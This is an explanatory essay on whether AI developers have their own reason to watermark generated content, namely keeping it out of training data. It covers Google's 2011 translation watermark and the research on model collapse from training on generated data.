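# Clean training data as a reason for AI developers to mark generated content

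## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

Provenance marking means giving a text, image, recording or video a machine-readable sign of where it came from. Since generative AI came into wide use, most calls for it have appealed to the public interest: people should be able to tell when a machine produced what they are reading or watching. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists spam and targeted deception among the problems lawmakers hope to limit this way. It also describes how the White House obtained voluntary promises from major AI companies to develop watermarks or similar mechanisms. On this view, marking is a burden on the company and mostly benefits other people.

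AI companies may also want to mark generated content to keep their own training data clean. They gather much of that data from the web, a growing share of the web is AI-generated, and careless training on AI output can make later models worse. Marks could help a company recognise generated content and leave it out. If this motive is strong enough, companies would mark their systems' output without being forced to, and the public might be able to use the marks for free. Researchers at Google published a version of this idea, with a method and measurements, in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT.

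### From the web to the model and back

Developers need more text than anyone could commission, so they collect existing text. *More Data Collection* (2012), a set of university lecture slides on building machine translation systems, lists the steps: copy whole web sites, extract the text from the page code, identify its language, split it into sentences, and remove duplicates. Translation systems learn from parallel text, which is the same passage in two languages, so their builders must also find pages that are translations of each other and match up the sentences. According to the slides, Google extracted 4.9 billion words of French–English parallel text from a crawl of 2.5 billion pages in several languages. Builders of today's language models start in much the same way but don't need to match translations. None of these steps determines whether a person wrote the page.

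Generated content gets back into training data through ordinary publishing. Someone asks a system for a product description or a translation and puts the result on a web site, and the next crawl collects it. Scientific American pointed to news outlets that publish AI-generated articles and to Wikipedia editors who want to use language models for the encyclopedia. Generated content may also enter through crowd-work platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where developers pay people to label training data, because a worker can hand the task to a chatbot. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They described "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety when each generation of models learns from the output of the last, and suggested that the parties who build and deploy language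 models share the information needed to determine where content came from.

### Marks, keys and detectors

Some provenance marks are stored alongside the content, while others, called watermarks, are embedded in it. In an image, a watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels. In text, it is a statistical bias in the choice of words, too slight for a reader to notice. A program called a detector measures this bias and calculates how likely it is to have occurred by chance. To do this, it needs the secret key that determines which words or pixels the watermark favours.

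Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. It can state, for example, which program made a picture, and it carries a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard and calls its records Content Credentials. Anyone with suitable software can read one, but the record is easily lost, since a screenshot of the picture won't include it. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* raised the possibility of using such credentials to keep generated images out of training sets, but offered much less hope for text.

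A detector's recall is the share of marked items it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. When developers clean data by removing unwanted material before training, a miss leaves some machine text in the collection and a false positive throws out some good human writing. Neither error does much harm in a collection of billions of words, but errors matter far more when a teacher relies on a detector to accuse a student of cheating.

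### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Generated content in training data harms later models.
2. Marks let developers find that content and remove it.
3. What a developer gains by removing it is worth more than marking costs.
4. The same marks help the public tell where content came from.

Any of these can fail even if the others hold. The harm might be slight, or might arise only under training practices that a competent developer would avoid anyway. Safety is another possible reason, besides quality, to keep AI text out of training data. A commenter on *Watermarking considered overrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, valued watermarks because they let developers filter out this text. The commenter's concern was that a model trained on it may learn to predict what another, possibly dangerous, AI would write.

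How much generated content a developer can remove from its training data by detecting marks depends on coverage, the share of all generated content that carries a mark the developer can read. If a company marks everything it generates but holds a tenth of the market and has no access to anyone else's key, its coverage is a tenth, however good its detector. Developers also have other ways to clean data, so marks help only by catching generated content that those methods would miss.

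The first company to mark its output risks losing customers to competitors. *Watermarking is a no go*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the examples of a marketer who wants to rank high in search results and a student who has a chatbot do homework, both of whom would prefer a system that leaves no trace. Marking can also change how a model behaves. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents watermarks as a way to protect public trust and future training data, but reports that they disturbed the safety and helpfulness of seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

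A watermark is of no use to members of the public who cannot run the detector. The interests of the company and the public diverge most easily over access to the detector, and recent versions of the proposal differ on this point. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) lists keeping synthetic text out of training data as one motive for its method, after election manipulation, fake news and cheating on coursework, and notes that the detector could be public or private. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) focuses on model collapse and presents an image watermark designed to address it.

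Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, have made the fullest case that watermarking serves a company's own interests. They start with the commercial problem that a text watermark used against misuse offers the company little and may drive customers away. They argue that the company can avoid this problem by using the watermark privately, to filter its own generated text out of its training data. Customers are unlikely to notice the mark, and nobody outside the company needs the detector. Edits that damage the mark also matter less, because text that a person has reworked may be better training material anyway. This answers the commercial problem well but gives up the benefit to the public, who cannot use the mark to identify generated text.

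### Google's watermark for translations

The first clear case, *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011), had the same private character. Four Google researchers and a co-author at Johns Hopkins University wrote it. At the time, Google's statistical translation system learned how phrases correspond by counting them in parallel text, much of it mined from the web. Website owners were using free services such as Google Translate to produce foreign-language versions of their pages. Google could mistake such a page for a human translation and train the next version of the system on it, "reinforcing the errors committed by earlier versions of the algorithm". In *More Data Collection*, a lecturer who credited two of the paper's authors for many of his slides told students that a newly trained system reverted to behaving like the old one, though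 the slides offer no measurements of this.

To estimate the size of the problem, Venugopal and colleagues mined pairs of matching documents in several languages and searched the page code for plug-ins that translate a site automatically and publish the result. The highest shares of mined content on pages with these plug-ins were 50.6% for Tagalog, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician, each paired with English. These figures describe mined parallel text, which is a small and unusual part of the web in any language. The researchers did not report how much of the material came from Google's own system. Their search would have missed any translation that a site owner had pasted in, so the true shares may have been higher.

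#### How the mark works

The method works because a sentence usually has several acceptable translations. The system ranks its candidates, 100 per sentence in the experiments, and normally publishes the best. To place a watermark, it passes each candidate through a secret hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros. The same text always gives the same string, but the string looks random and is unrelated to the text's meaning. The system then publishes a good candidate whose string has unusually many ones.

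Suppose the system is choosing among three French translations of "The meeting starts at noon", all about equally good, and the hash gives eight bits per sentence.

| Candidate | Hash | Ones |
|---|---|---|
| La réunion commence à midi. | 01001101 | 4 |
| La réunion débute à midi. | 10010010 | 3 |
| La séance commence à midi. | 11011011 | 6 |

The system publishes the third. A reader notices nothing, since nobody without the hash function can tell that this wording is special.

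Detection runs the other way. Google's crawler finds a page, the detector hashes every sentence on it, joins the strings and counts the ones. In text that the system did not mark, each bit should behave like the toss of a fair coin. The detector therefore computes a p-value, the probability that a fair coin tossed n times would give at least as many heads as the x ones it has counted:

p = [C(n, x) + C(n, x+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

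Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. For the single sentence above, with six ones in eight bits, the sum is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 14%. About one unmarked sentence in seven would have at least as many ones, so the result is almost no evidence that the sentence was marked. But if a page has four such sentences, the count is 24 ones in 32 bits and the probability falls to 0.35%, about one in 290. Venugopal and colleagues flagged a document when the p-value was below 5%, which for 32 bits means 22 ones or more. A slight preference that is undetectable in any one sentence can thus be detected over a whole document, but short texts are hard to classify.

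Google applied for a patent on the method, *Watermarking of structured results and watermark generation*, in November 2011 and received it in July 2014. The patent contrasts a string of 27 ones and 5 zeros with one of 15 ones and 17 zeros. By the formula, 32 flips of a fair coin, with heads counted as ones, would give at least 27 ones about once in 17,700 tries and at least 15 ones 70% of the time. The claims make the purpose clear by describing the marked output as content "not appropriate for machine learning by a language translation model".

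#### What it cost and what it caught

Always choosing the string with the most ones would sometimes mean publishing a poor translation. The researchers therefore scored each candidate by its contribution to the watermark minus a penalty for lost quality, and adjusted the balance between the two. The penalty that worked best used the translation system's estimate of how much worse the candidate was than the top-ranked one.

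They measured quality with BLEU, the standard automatic score for machine translation. BLEU compares the system's output with a human translation of the same text. It calculates what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appears in the human translation. It then combines these shares into a score from 0 to 100, with a penalty if the output is too short. Because BLEU measures overlap with one particular translation, an equally good translation that uses different words can score lower.

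Venugopal and colleagues set 0.2 BLEU points as the largest acceptable loss. Their English-to-French system scored 26.45 without a watermark, so the lowest acceptable score was 26.25. The loss looks modest beside the gain from mining the web, which according to the lecture slides had added 1.95 points to a French–English system on one test. With a 0.2-point loss, the detector recognised 85% of the marked French text, counted by words. A cruder method, which took whichever of the top two candidates had the stronger mark, reached almost 90% but lowered the score by about 0.4 points. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, recall at the 0.2 limit was above 90%.

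These figures come from a version that hashes whole sentences, which is fragile because changing one word gives the sentence an entirely new string. The researchers therefore tried hashing every run of three, four and five consecutive words separately. A sentence of 20 words contains 51 such runs, and changing one word affects at most 12 of them, so most of the mark should survive light editing. Hashing single words would have been more robust still, but common words recur often and always hash to the same bits, which skews the count in ordinary human text and produces false alarms.

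The version meant to be more robust had lower recall, which fell from 85% to 77% for French at the same 0.2-point loss. Google's inventors give one likely reason in the patent, which is that alternative translations of a sentence share most of their short word sequences, so the system has little to choose between. The false positive rate also rose, from about 2% for whole sentences to either 4.7% or 7.5%, as the paper gives two figures for French. The researchers expected this version to be more robust, but they did not test this by editing the marked translations and counting what the detector still found. They also did not train a system on the cleaned data to see whether its translations improved.

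About half of the Tagalog data is machine translation. On the generous assumptions that all of that translation came from Google and carried the mark, and that the French error rates apply, such a detector would catch 77% of it. By rough calculation, removing that text would cut the machine-translated share to about a fifth, but would also remove a few percent of the human text.

#### A mark for Google alone

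Venugopal and colleagues formally required that nobody without access to the generating algorithms be able to detect that a collection carries the watermark. Only the hash and the selection rule were secret. The system would mark every translation it gave out, so that outsiders could not compare marked and unmarked versions. The watermark would therefore not have helped a competitor mining the same pages, or a reader who wondered whether a person had translated the page. This limit came more from the watermark's purpose than from the technique, since the patent allows one party to place the mark and another to check for it.

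### Did Google use it?

The best evidence on whether Google marked translations in its live service is a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, at a NASA conference at Stanford in February 2014. According to The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem* (2014), Norvig said that Google had tried to fingerprint its translations through particular choices of word and syntax, but had retired the scheme because it was not effective. Venugopal and colleagues reported experiments but wrote nothing about the live service, and a patent does not prove that Google used the method.

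In *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem* (Murray, 2014), a professional forum thread about the article, a translator who cited the recording gave a slightly different account. Norvig reportedly described an experimental method that classed every word as "even" or "odd" and favoured phrases made up entirely of one kind. By this account, Google no longer used the method but might again. This sounds like a simplified description of the 2011 idea, though neither account connects the two.

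So Google probably tried something close to the published scheme. No source shows that it marked all of Google Translate's output, or how long the trial ran. "Not effective" could mean that the detector missed too much, or that it worked well but made no difference to the translations.

Norvig told the audience that Google mostly dealt with the problem by judging the quality of a site, keeping text from those that looked good and discarding the rest. "It's not a big problem yet – it could get worse," he said. Google could also make bulk translation harder to get. In 2011, it announced that it would close the interface through which other programs used Google Translate. Mother Jones' *Spammers Ruin Yet Another Cool Thing* (2011) quoted a translation blogger, Kirti Vashee, who blamed the mass of poor translations that the interface had put on the web, though this was an outsider's inference.

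An independent test published in 2014, the year of Norvig's remark, gave some support to his lack of alarm. In *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT*, Simard (2014) mixed known amounts of machine translation into human-translated data and trained new systems on the mixture. He compared these with systems trained after he had removed every machine-translated passage, as a perfect detector would. When less than 20% of the added data was machine-translated, this cleaning made almost no difference in most cases. In a Chinese-to-English test, even additions that were entirely machine-translated helped, apparently because they were better than what the starting system could produce. Simard concluded that building a detector just to clean training data was probably not worth a heavy investment.

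His systems were small, he tested only one round of training, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how much machine translation the web contained. He also found that cleaning mattered more as the machine-translated share rose. With European Parliament proceedings, extra data stopped helping once about half of it was machine translation, roughly the share Google had found for Tagalog. Google may have had little to gain from a watermark for French, where it had billions of words to draw on, but it had a better reason to want one for languages with few published human translations.

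## How much does generated content in training data harm a model?

Simard tested only one round of training on machine output, but model collapse develops over many rounds, as each generation of models passes its mistakes to the next. Researchers agree that enough rounds can ruin a model. They disagree about whether this will happen under the conditions in which companies train, and that depends largely on how much human data stays in the training set.

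### Why rare cases disappear first

A generative model estimates how probable each possible sentence or image is, and produces new ones according to that estimate. Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error in the estimate. The main one is sampling, because a finite training set may not include rare items. The second is the model's limited capacity. If the real data form two separate clusters and the model can represent only one, it will stretch that one across both and produce items from the empty gap between them. The third is imperfect training, which can give even a model with enough capacity a poor fit. More data reduces sampling error but does not eliminate the other two.

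Sampling error alone can permanently remove rare content from training data. Suppose a word occurs once in a corpus of a million words, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly generates a new corpus of the same size. The word will occur once on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it won't occur at all. If it doesn't, a model that learns its frequencies from the new corpus will give the word a probability of zero, and so will every later model trained only on that model's output.

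*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast words disappear when each generation of a model learns only from the previous one. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive. The chance depends on how many times the word occurs and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so a larger crawl protects a word only if it contains more examples of it.

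With numerical data, the same process shows up as narrowing. Take a bell curve with a certain mean and variance, the variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood (that is, choose the curve under which those numbers are most probable), draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted curve is centred on the sample's own mean, which always lies at least as close to the sample as the true mean does. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and the shortfall compounds:

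expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% remains after 100 generations. A typical run ends with about 13%. The average is higher because the distribution happens to widen in a few runs.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance removes the bias. Shumailov and colleagues make this correction in their theorem, which keeps the expected variance constant, but they prove that the variance in any single run still falls to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original. After 100 generations, a typical corrected run retains about 36% of its variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on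 Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, since a developer can afford only one.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. When there is a lot of data, sampling error takes a very long time to cause late collapse. For the bell curve, Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to n. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation for a model that only learns frequencies. They concluded that with the quadrillion or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text thought to exist, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse approaching.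 Their calculation leaves out limited capacity and imperfect training, so it doesn't predict what will happen to real language models, but it does make early collapse the more pressing concern.

### The founding experiments

In the experiment that made model collapse famous, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new text. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

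They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original collection. They repeated the cycle for several generations and ran each experiment five times. When they kept none of the original articles, the later models still learned part of the task but did worse than the first. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

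In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set and found only minor degradation. They also trained the models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference. Still, this version is much closer to the situation of a company that crawls the web.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline worse because it looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual ones before the next model is trained. They suspected that the many repeated phrases in the output might explain the decline, but when they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

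Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, training a new model from scratch in every generation. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Their main experiments used StyleGAN2 to generate faces and a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits. When each generation was trained only on generated images, both quality and variety fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generation of faces grew stronger in each later one, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

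People who publish generated images tend to pick the best-looking ones, and many image generators have a setting that improves typical quality but reduces variety. Alemohammad and colleagues imitated this by sampling closer to the most typical images. The digits stayed legible, but variety disappeared faster, until the model produced much the same ten digits every time. A developer who checks only whether individual outputs look good would miss this kind of damage.

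Keeping one fixed set of real faces in the training data alongside generated images slowed the decline but did not stop it over the generations tested. When every generation received enough new real images, quality and variety did not decline from one generation to the next. Web crawls most closely resemble this second arrangement because they collect new human work as well as machine output, provided that people keep publishing enough.

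### Replacement and accumulation

The most severe results above come from replacement, in which each generation's output takes the place of all earlier data. In practice, earlier data remains on the web after a model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore studied accumulation, in which generated data is added to the earlier data, and found a very different result.

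Their mathematics concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. Earlier work had shown that under replacement the error of the nth model, measured on real data, is

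[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × n

Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it is

[σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The expression in square brackets is the first model's error. Under replacement, each round adds its full noise to the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, the ith batch is only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as much. Error grows with the square of that movement, so the batch adds 1/i² times the first model's error. The sum of these 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many batches are added.

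Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might by itself explain the advantage. The researchers therefore considered a third arrangement, in which the training set grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The table shows the error for each arrangement as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replacement, fixed size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
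|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but without the original examples the error still grows without limit. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), reached the compatible conclusion that, for regression and bell curves, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the developer retains the data.

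In the accumulation column, the models avoid collapse, but generated data still harms them. The tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first, yet its error is 55% higher. If the nine added batches had been human data, its error would have fallen to roughly a tenth of the first model's. A perfect detector that removed every generated example would cut the error from 1.55 to 1, or by about a third. That is worth having, but most of the gap between 1.55 and 0.1 comes from the lack of new human data, which no detector can supply.

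Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested real generative models. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the earlier training data, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When generated stories were added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell for every model size and sampling setting tested. A model that generates drug-like molecules behaved similarly over eight generations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the language experiment shows that accumulating data preserved performance on stories of that kind, but it provides little evidence about the full range of human writing.

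In tests on face images with an older type of image generator, however, error kept rising under accumulation, although much more slowly than under replacement. The images also became less varied. The models still produced both men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Even if average error stays bounded in one kind of model, another kind may still lose rare features.

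### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also studied linear regression, but asked what happens when a fixed share of the training data is generated and the total grows very large. For a simple version of the problem, with plenty of data, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the generated share, and c² measures the systematic difference between the generated answers and the true ones. The first term shrinks as the developer collects more data, but the second does not depend on n, so the error cannot fall below it. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and stress that a generated share as small as 1% can cause it.

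The 1% figure is correct, but it sounds worse than it is, because the floor grows with the square of the generated share. The floor is c²/10,000 at a 1% share, c²/100 at 10%, and c²/4 at 50%. If σ² and c² both equal one, the floor matches the ordinary error at 100 examples per input with a 10% share, and at 10,000 with a 1% share. A small share of generated data does eventually stop the gains from scale, but the model may already be very accurate by then.

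The researchers also considered a developer who knows which examples are generated and can give them less weight. As the amount of data grows, the best weight for bad generated data approaches zero, which amounts to discarding it. Within this model, that is a direct reason to know where data came from, and provenance marks could provide that information.

Their language experiments only partly fit the theory. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with stories generated by another model of the same size. The researchers expected the model to eventually stop improving with more training data, but moderate shares of generated stories mainly slowed the improvement. They also compared models of different depths, with up to 204 million parameters, trained on generated stories alone. The deeper models did better on smaller datasets and worse once the data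 exceeded about 30 billion tokens. This matched their prediction that larger models can reduce or worsen collapse, depending on the amount of data.

### What the disagreement is about

The two groups' results are compatible because the groups define collapse differently. In the accumulation experiment, the error levels off at about 1.64 times its starting value while the amount of data keeps growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they don't count a plateau as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues do, because a model trained on the same amount of real data would have kept improving.

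They also assume different things about generated data. In the accumulation model, generated answers are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite, noisy data, so larger batches would make them better. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the quality of the generated data in advance, so it stays equally bad however much of it arrives. This assumption suits a web filling up with the output of a mediocre system, but it is too pessimistic if generators keep improving. The floor disappears when c is zero, meaning that generated data follows the same pattern as real data.

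Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern distortion: shrinking variety, the merging of distinct groups, the loss of rare cases, or content that no real source would contain. The last is a change in how performance depends on the amount of data. The same results can count as collapse under some definitions but not others.

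When Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on a fixed set of real faces plus generated ones, a standard measure of distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because quality had stopped declining. The doubling would surely matter to a company that sells an image generator, even though it levelled off.

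Even a single paper can mix definitions of model collapse. The bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues states, in part, that the average distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean, which moves a little further from its starting point in each generation, rather than from the vanishing tails, so keeping rare cases in the data would not be the obvious cure.

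Schaeffer and colleagues also judged the experiments by how closely they resemble the training of leading models. Developers keep their old data, add more, and filter it with increasing care. Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Replacement experiments resemble this practice poorly. Two of the four researchers, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation paper, so they were not neutral judges. Still, it is hard to argue that companies discard all their human data between models.

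Pure accumulation is not quite realistic either, because a developer cannot train on all the data that has accumulated and so takes a sample. If generated content keeps growing as a share of that data, each sample contains less human data than the one before. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appeared to stabilise in experiments on this arrangement, but in early 2025 there was no proof that it must.

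### Checking generated data before training on it

In practice, a person or a program often rejects the worst generated data before training, which the theory so far leaves out. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes two goals that such measures could aim for, limiting the decline and making sure that later models are at least as good as the first. According to the paper, the second goal had so far required information from outside the loop, such as fresh real data or a verifier that selects among generated examples.

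*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a regression model trained on generated examples that a verifier has filtered. The verifier has an estimate of the right answer and accepts only examples consistent with it. This removes some of the random error, so the next model can be better than the last. But each round also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. In the long run the model settles on that estimate, and if it is biased, the early gains level off or reverse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up.

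In their image experiment, they trained a simple generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, it eventually produced clear digits that looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without one, the digits degraded badly. Experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model that summarises news articles also agreed with the theory.

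Human review complicates the case for removing all generated content. Someone who publishes a machine-written article has usually read it first and may have corrected it. Spam sites, however, publish thousands of pages that nobody has checked. Selecting content by taste can also reduce variety even as it improves quality, as the image experiments showed.

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned recent open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a growing set of generated exercises, and had a stronger outside model check the answers. On mathematics and science questions, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 71.1% before fine-tuning, 71.9% after training on human data and 71.5% after training on exercises from a standard generation method. It averaged 72.9% with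 their own method, which aimed new exercises at the model's weaknesses, so well-chosen generated data did better than the human data.

The averages hid changes in individual skills. Training on generated data made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at ones it was poor at, such as algebra. Luo and colleagues call this a polarisation of competence. It resembles the loss of rare cases in the bell-curve and word examples, and it occurred even though a strong model had checked the answers. Checking each answer does not ensure that the questions cover everything a model needs to practise.

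### Other companies' output

In most of these experiments, one model learns from its own output, but the web contains the output of many models. A private watermark, like Google's, identifies only its owner's content. If the harm came only from a developer's own output, a private watermark with good recall would solve the problem.

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models as points in a diagram, with an arrow from one model to another if the second learns from the first. They represent reliable sources, such as human data, as points that never change. They prove, for regression and a broader class of statistical models, that collapse depends on whether a model receives data from sources that have lost all connection to a reliable one.

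In one of their examples, model 4 learns only from itself and collapses. Model 5 learns from model 4 and a reliable source, model 2, but never from its own output. It also collapses, because model 4's growing errors keep reaching it. Removing a model's own output from its training data is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. It is not always necessary either, since a model can learn partly from itself and keep its error under control if it also gets enough reliable information. Major developers all train on large amounts of human data, so few of them are likely to resemble model 4.

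Training on other companies' output can even help a model. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied several companies that each have private data, share some public data, and retrain on a mixture of their original data and one another's generated text. Both their theory and their experiments with language models suggest that a model can pick up concepts missing from its own data that another company's model learned from private data. However, the models also become more alike. A developer that removed all rival output would avoid this convergence but lose the new information.

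A model's own output offers less, since it contains mostly what the model already knew. There may be another reason to remove it first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A second model trained on this data acquired the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. A watermark could identify such data, which filtering by meaning would miss. It is less clear whether traits pass this way between successive generations of a company's models, which may not share a base.

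The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much partial removal could help. Suppose a fifth of a collection is generated and a quarter of that comes from the developer's own systems. Removing the developer's own output lowers the generated share from 20% to about 16%. Because the formula squares this share, the floor under the error falls by 38%, more than the quarter of generated content removed. This estimate assumes all generated content is equally harmful.

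### Large models and realistic mixtures

This evidence doesn't establish how much the mix of human and generated content in a present-day crawl would harm a leading developer's model. The language models trained from scratch in the experiments above had between 9 and 204 million parameters and learned from simple stories. The work on models with billions of parameters concerns fine-tuning. A large model has more capacity and is trained on far more data, which should reduce some errors, but the results on model size from Dohmatob and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a larger model will always be harmed less.

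*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) reports retraining over ten generations on C4, a large collection of web text, with generated shares from 10% to 90%. According to its fitted equation, ten generations would raise perplexity by about 2% at a 10% share and by about 57% at a 50% share. These figures deserve caution because the equation assumes that damage grows with the square of the share, and because the fitted rate matches the paper's theoretical prediction more closely than its margin of error would lead one to expect. The general shape still agrees with the regression theory, in which low shares do little harm and high shares do a great deal.

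Researchers still draw very different conclusions from the literature. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. That is fair for a closed loop that has lost its original data, but a company that has kept its old crawls can train on them again. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error when generated data accumulates beside human data. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much, and they think the returns from additional data may change.

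The second view fits the evidence better, and it still gives developers a reason to clean their data. Losing rare material, such as minority dialects, unusual facts and specialised skills, may barely change a model's average score. Old crawls preserve what people wrote before generated text became common, which gives companies that collected early an advantage, as Shumailov and colleagues observed. But old crawls contain nothing about later events, so a developer that wants current knowledge has to collect it from a web with more generated content. Cleaning is therefore probably most useful for recent text, and for subjects and languages in which few people publish.

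## How do developers control generated content in training data today?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. Developers can deal with this text in several ways without provenance marks, and how much a mark could add depends on how well those methods work.

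### How much of the web is generated

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in training collections. They ran every page through Open Pangram, a small language model trained on labelled human and AI writing to tell the two apart. They also ran the pages with English text through Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to two other language models and needs no labelled examples.

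Both detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag differs from the share that is generated. The researchers measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing on the web, and measured recall on collections of text whose origin they knew. In simplified form, the correction starts from

share flagged = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

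which gives

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Open Pangram had a false positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages and a recall of about 72.5% on fully generated English text. If it flagged 27% of such pages, the true share of generated pages would be (27 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or 33%, because the generated pages it missed would outnumber the human pages it wrongly flagged. The full model lets error rates vary with language and kind of page, and gives a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the generated share of the whole web.

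That interval looks more precise than the evidence allows. The recall figures are based partly on text from 2023-era models, and text from newer models is harder to detect. Open Pangram's recall was only 36% outside English, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages missing from all the test collections.

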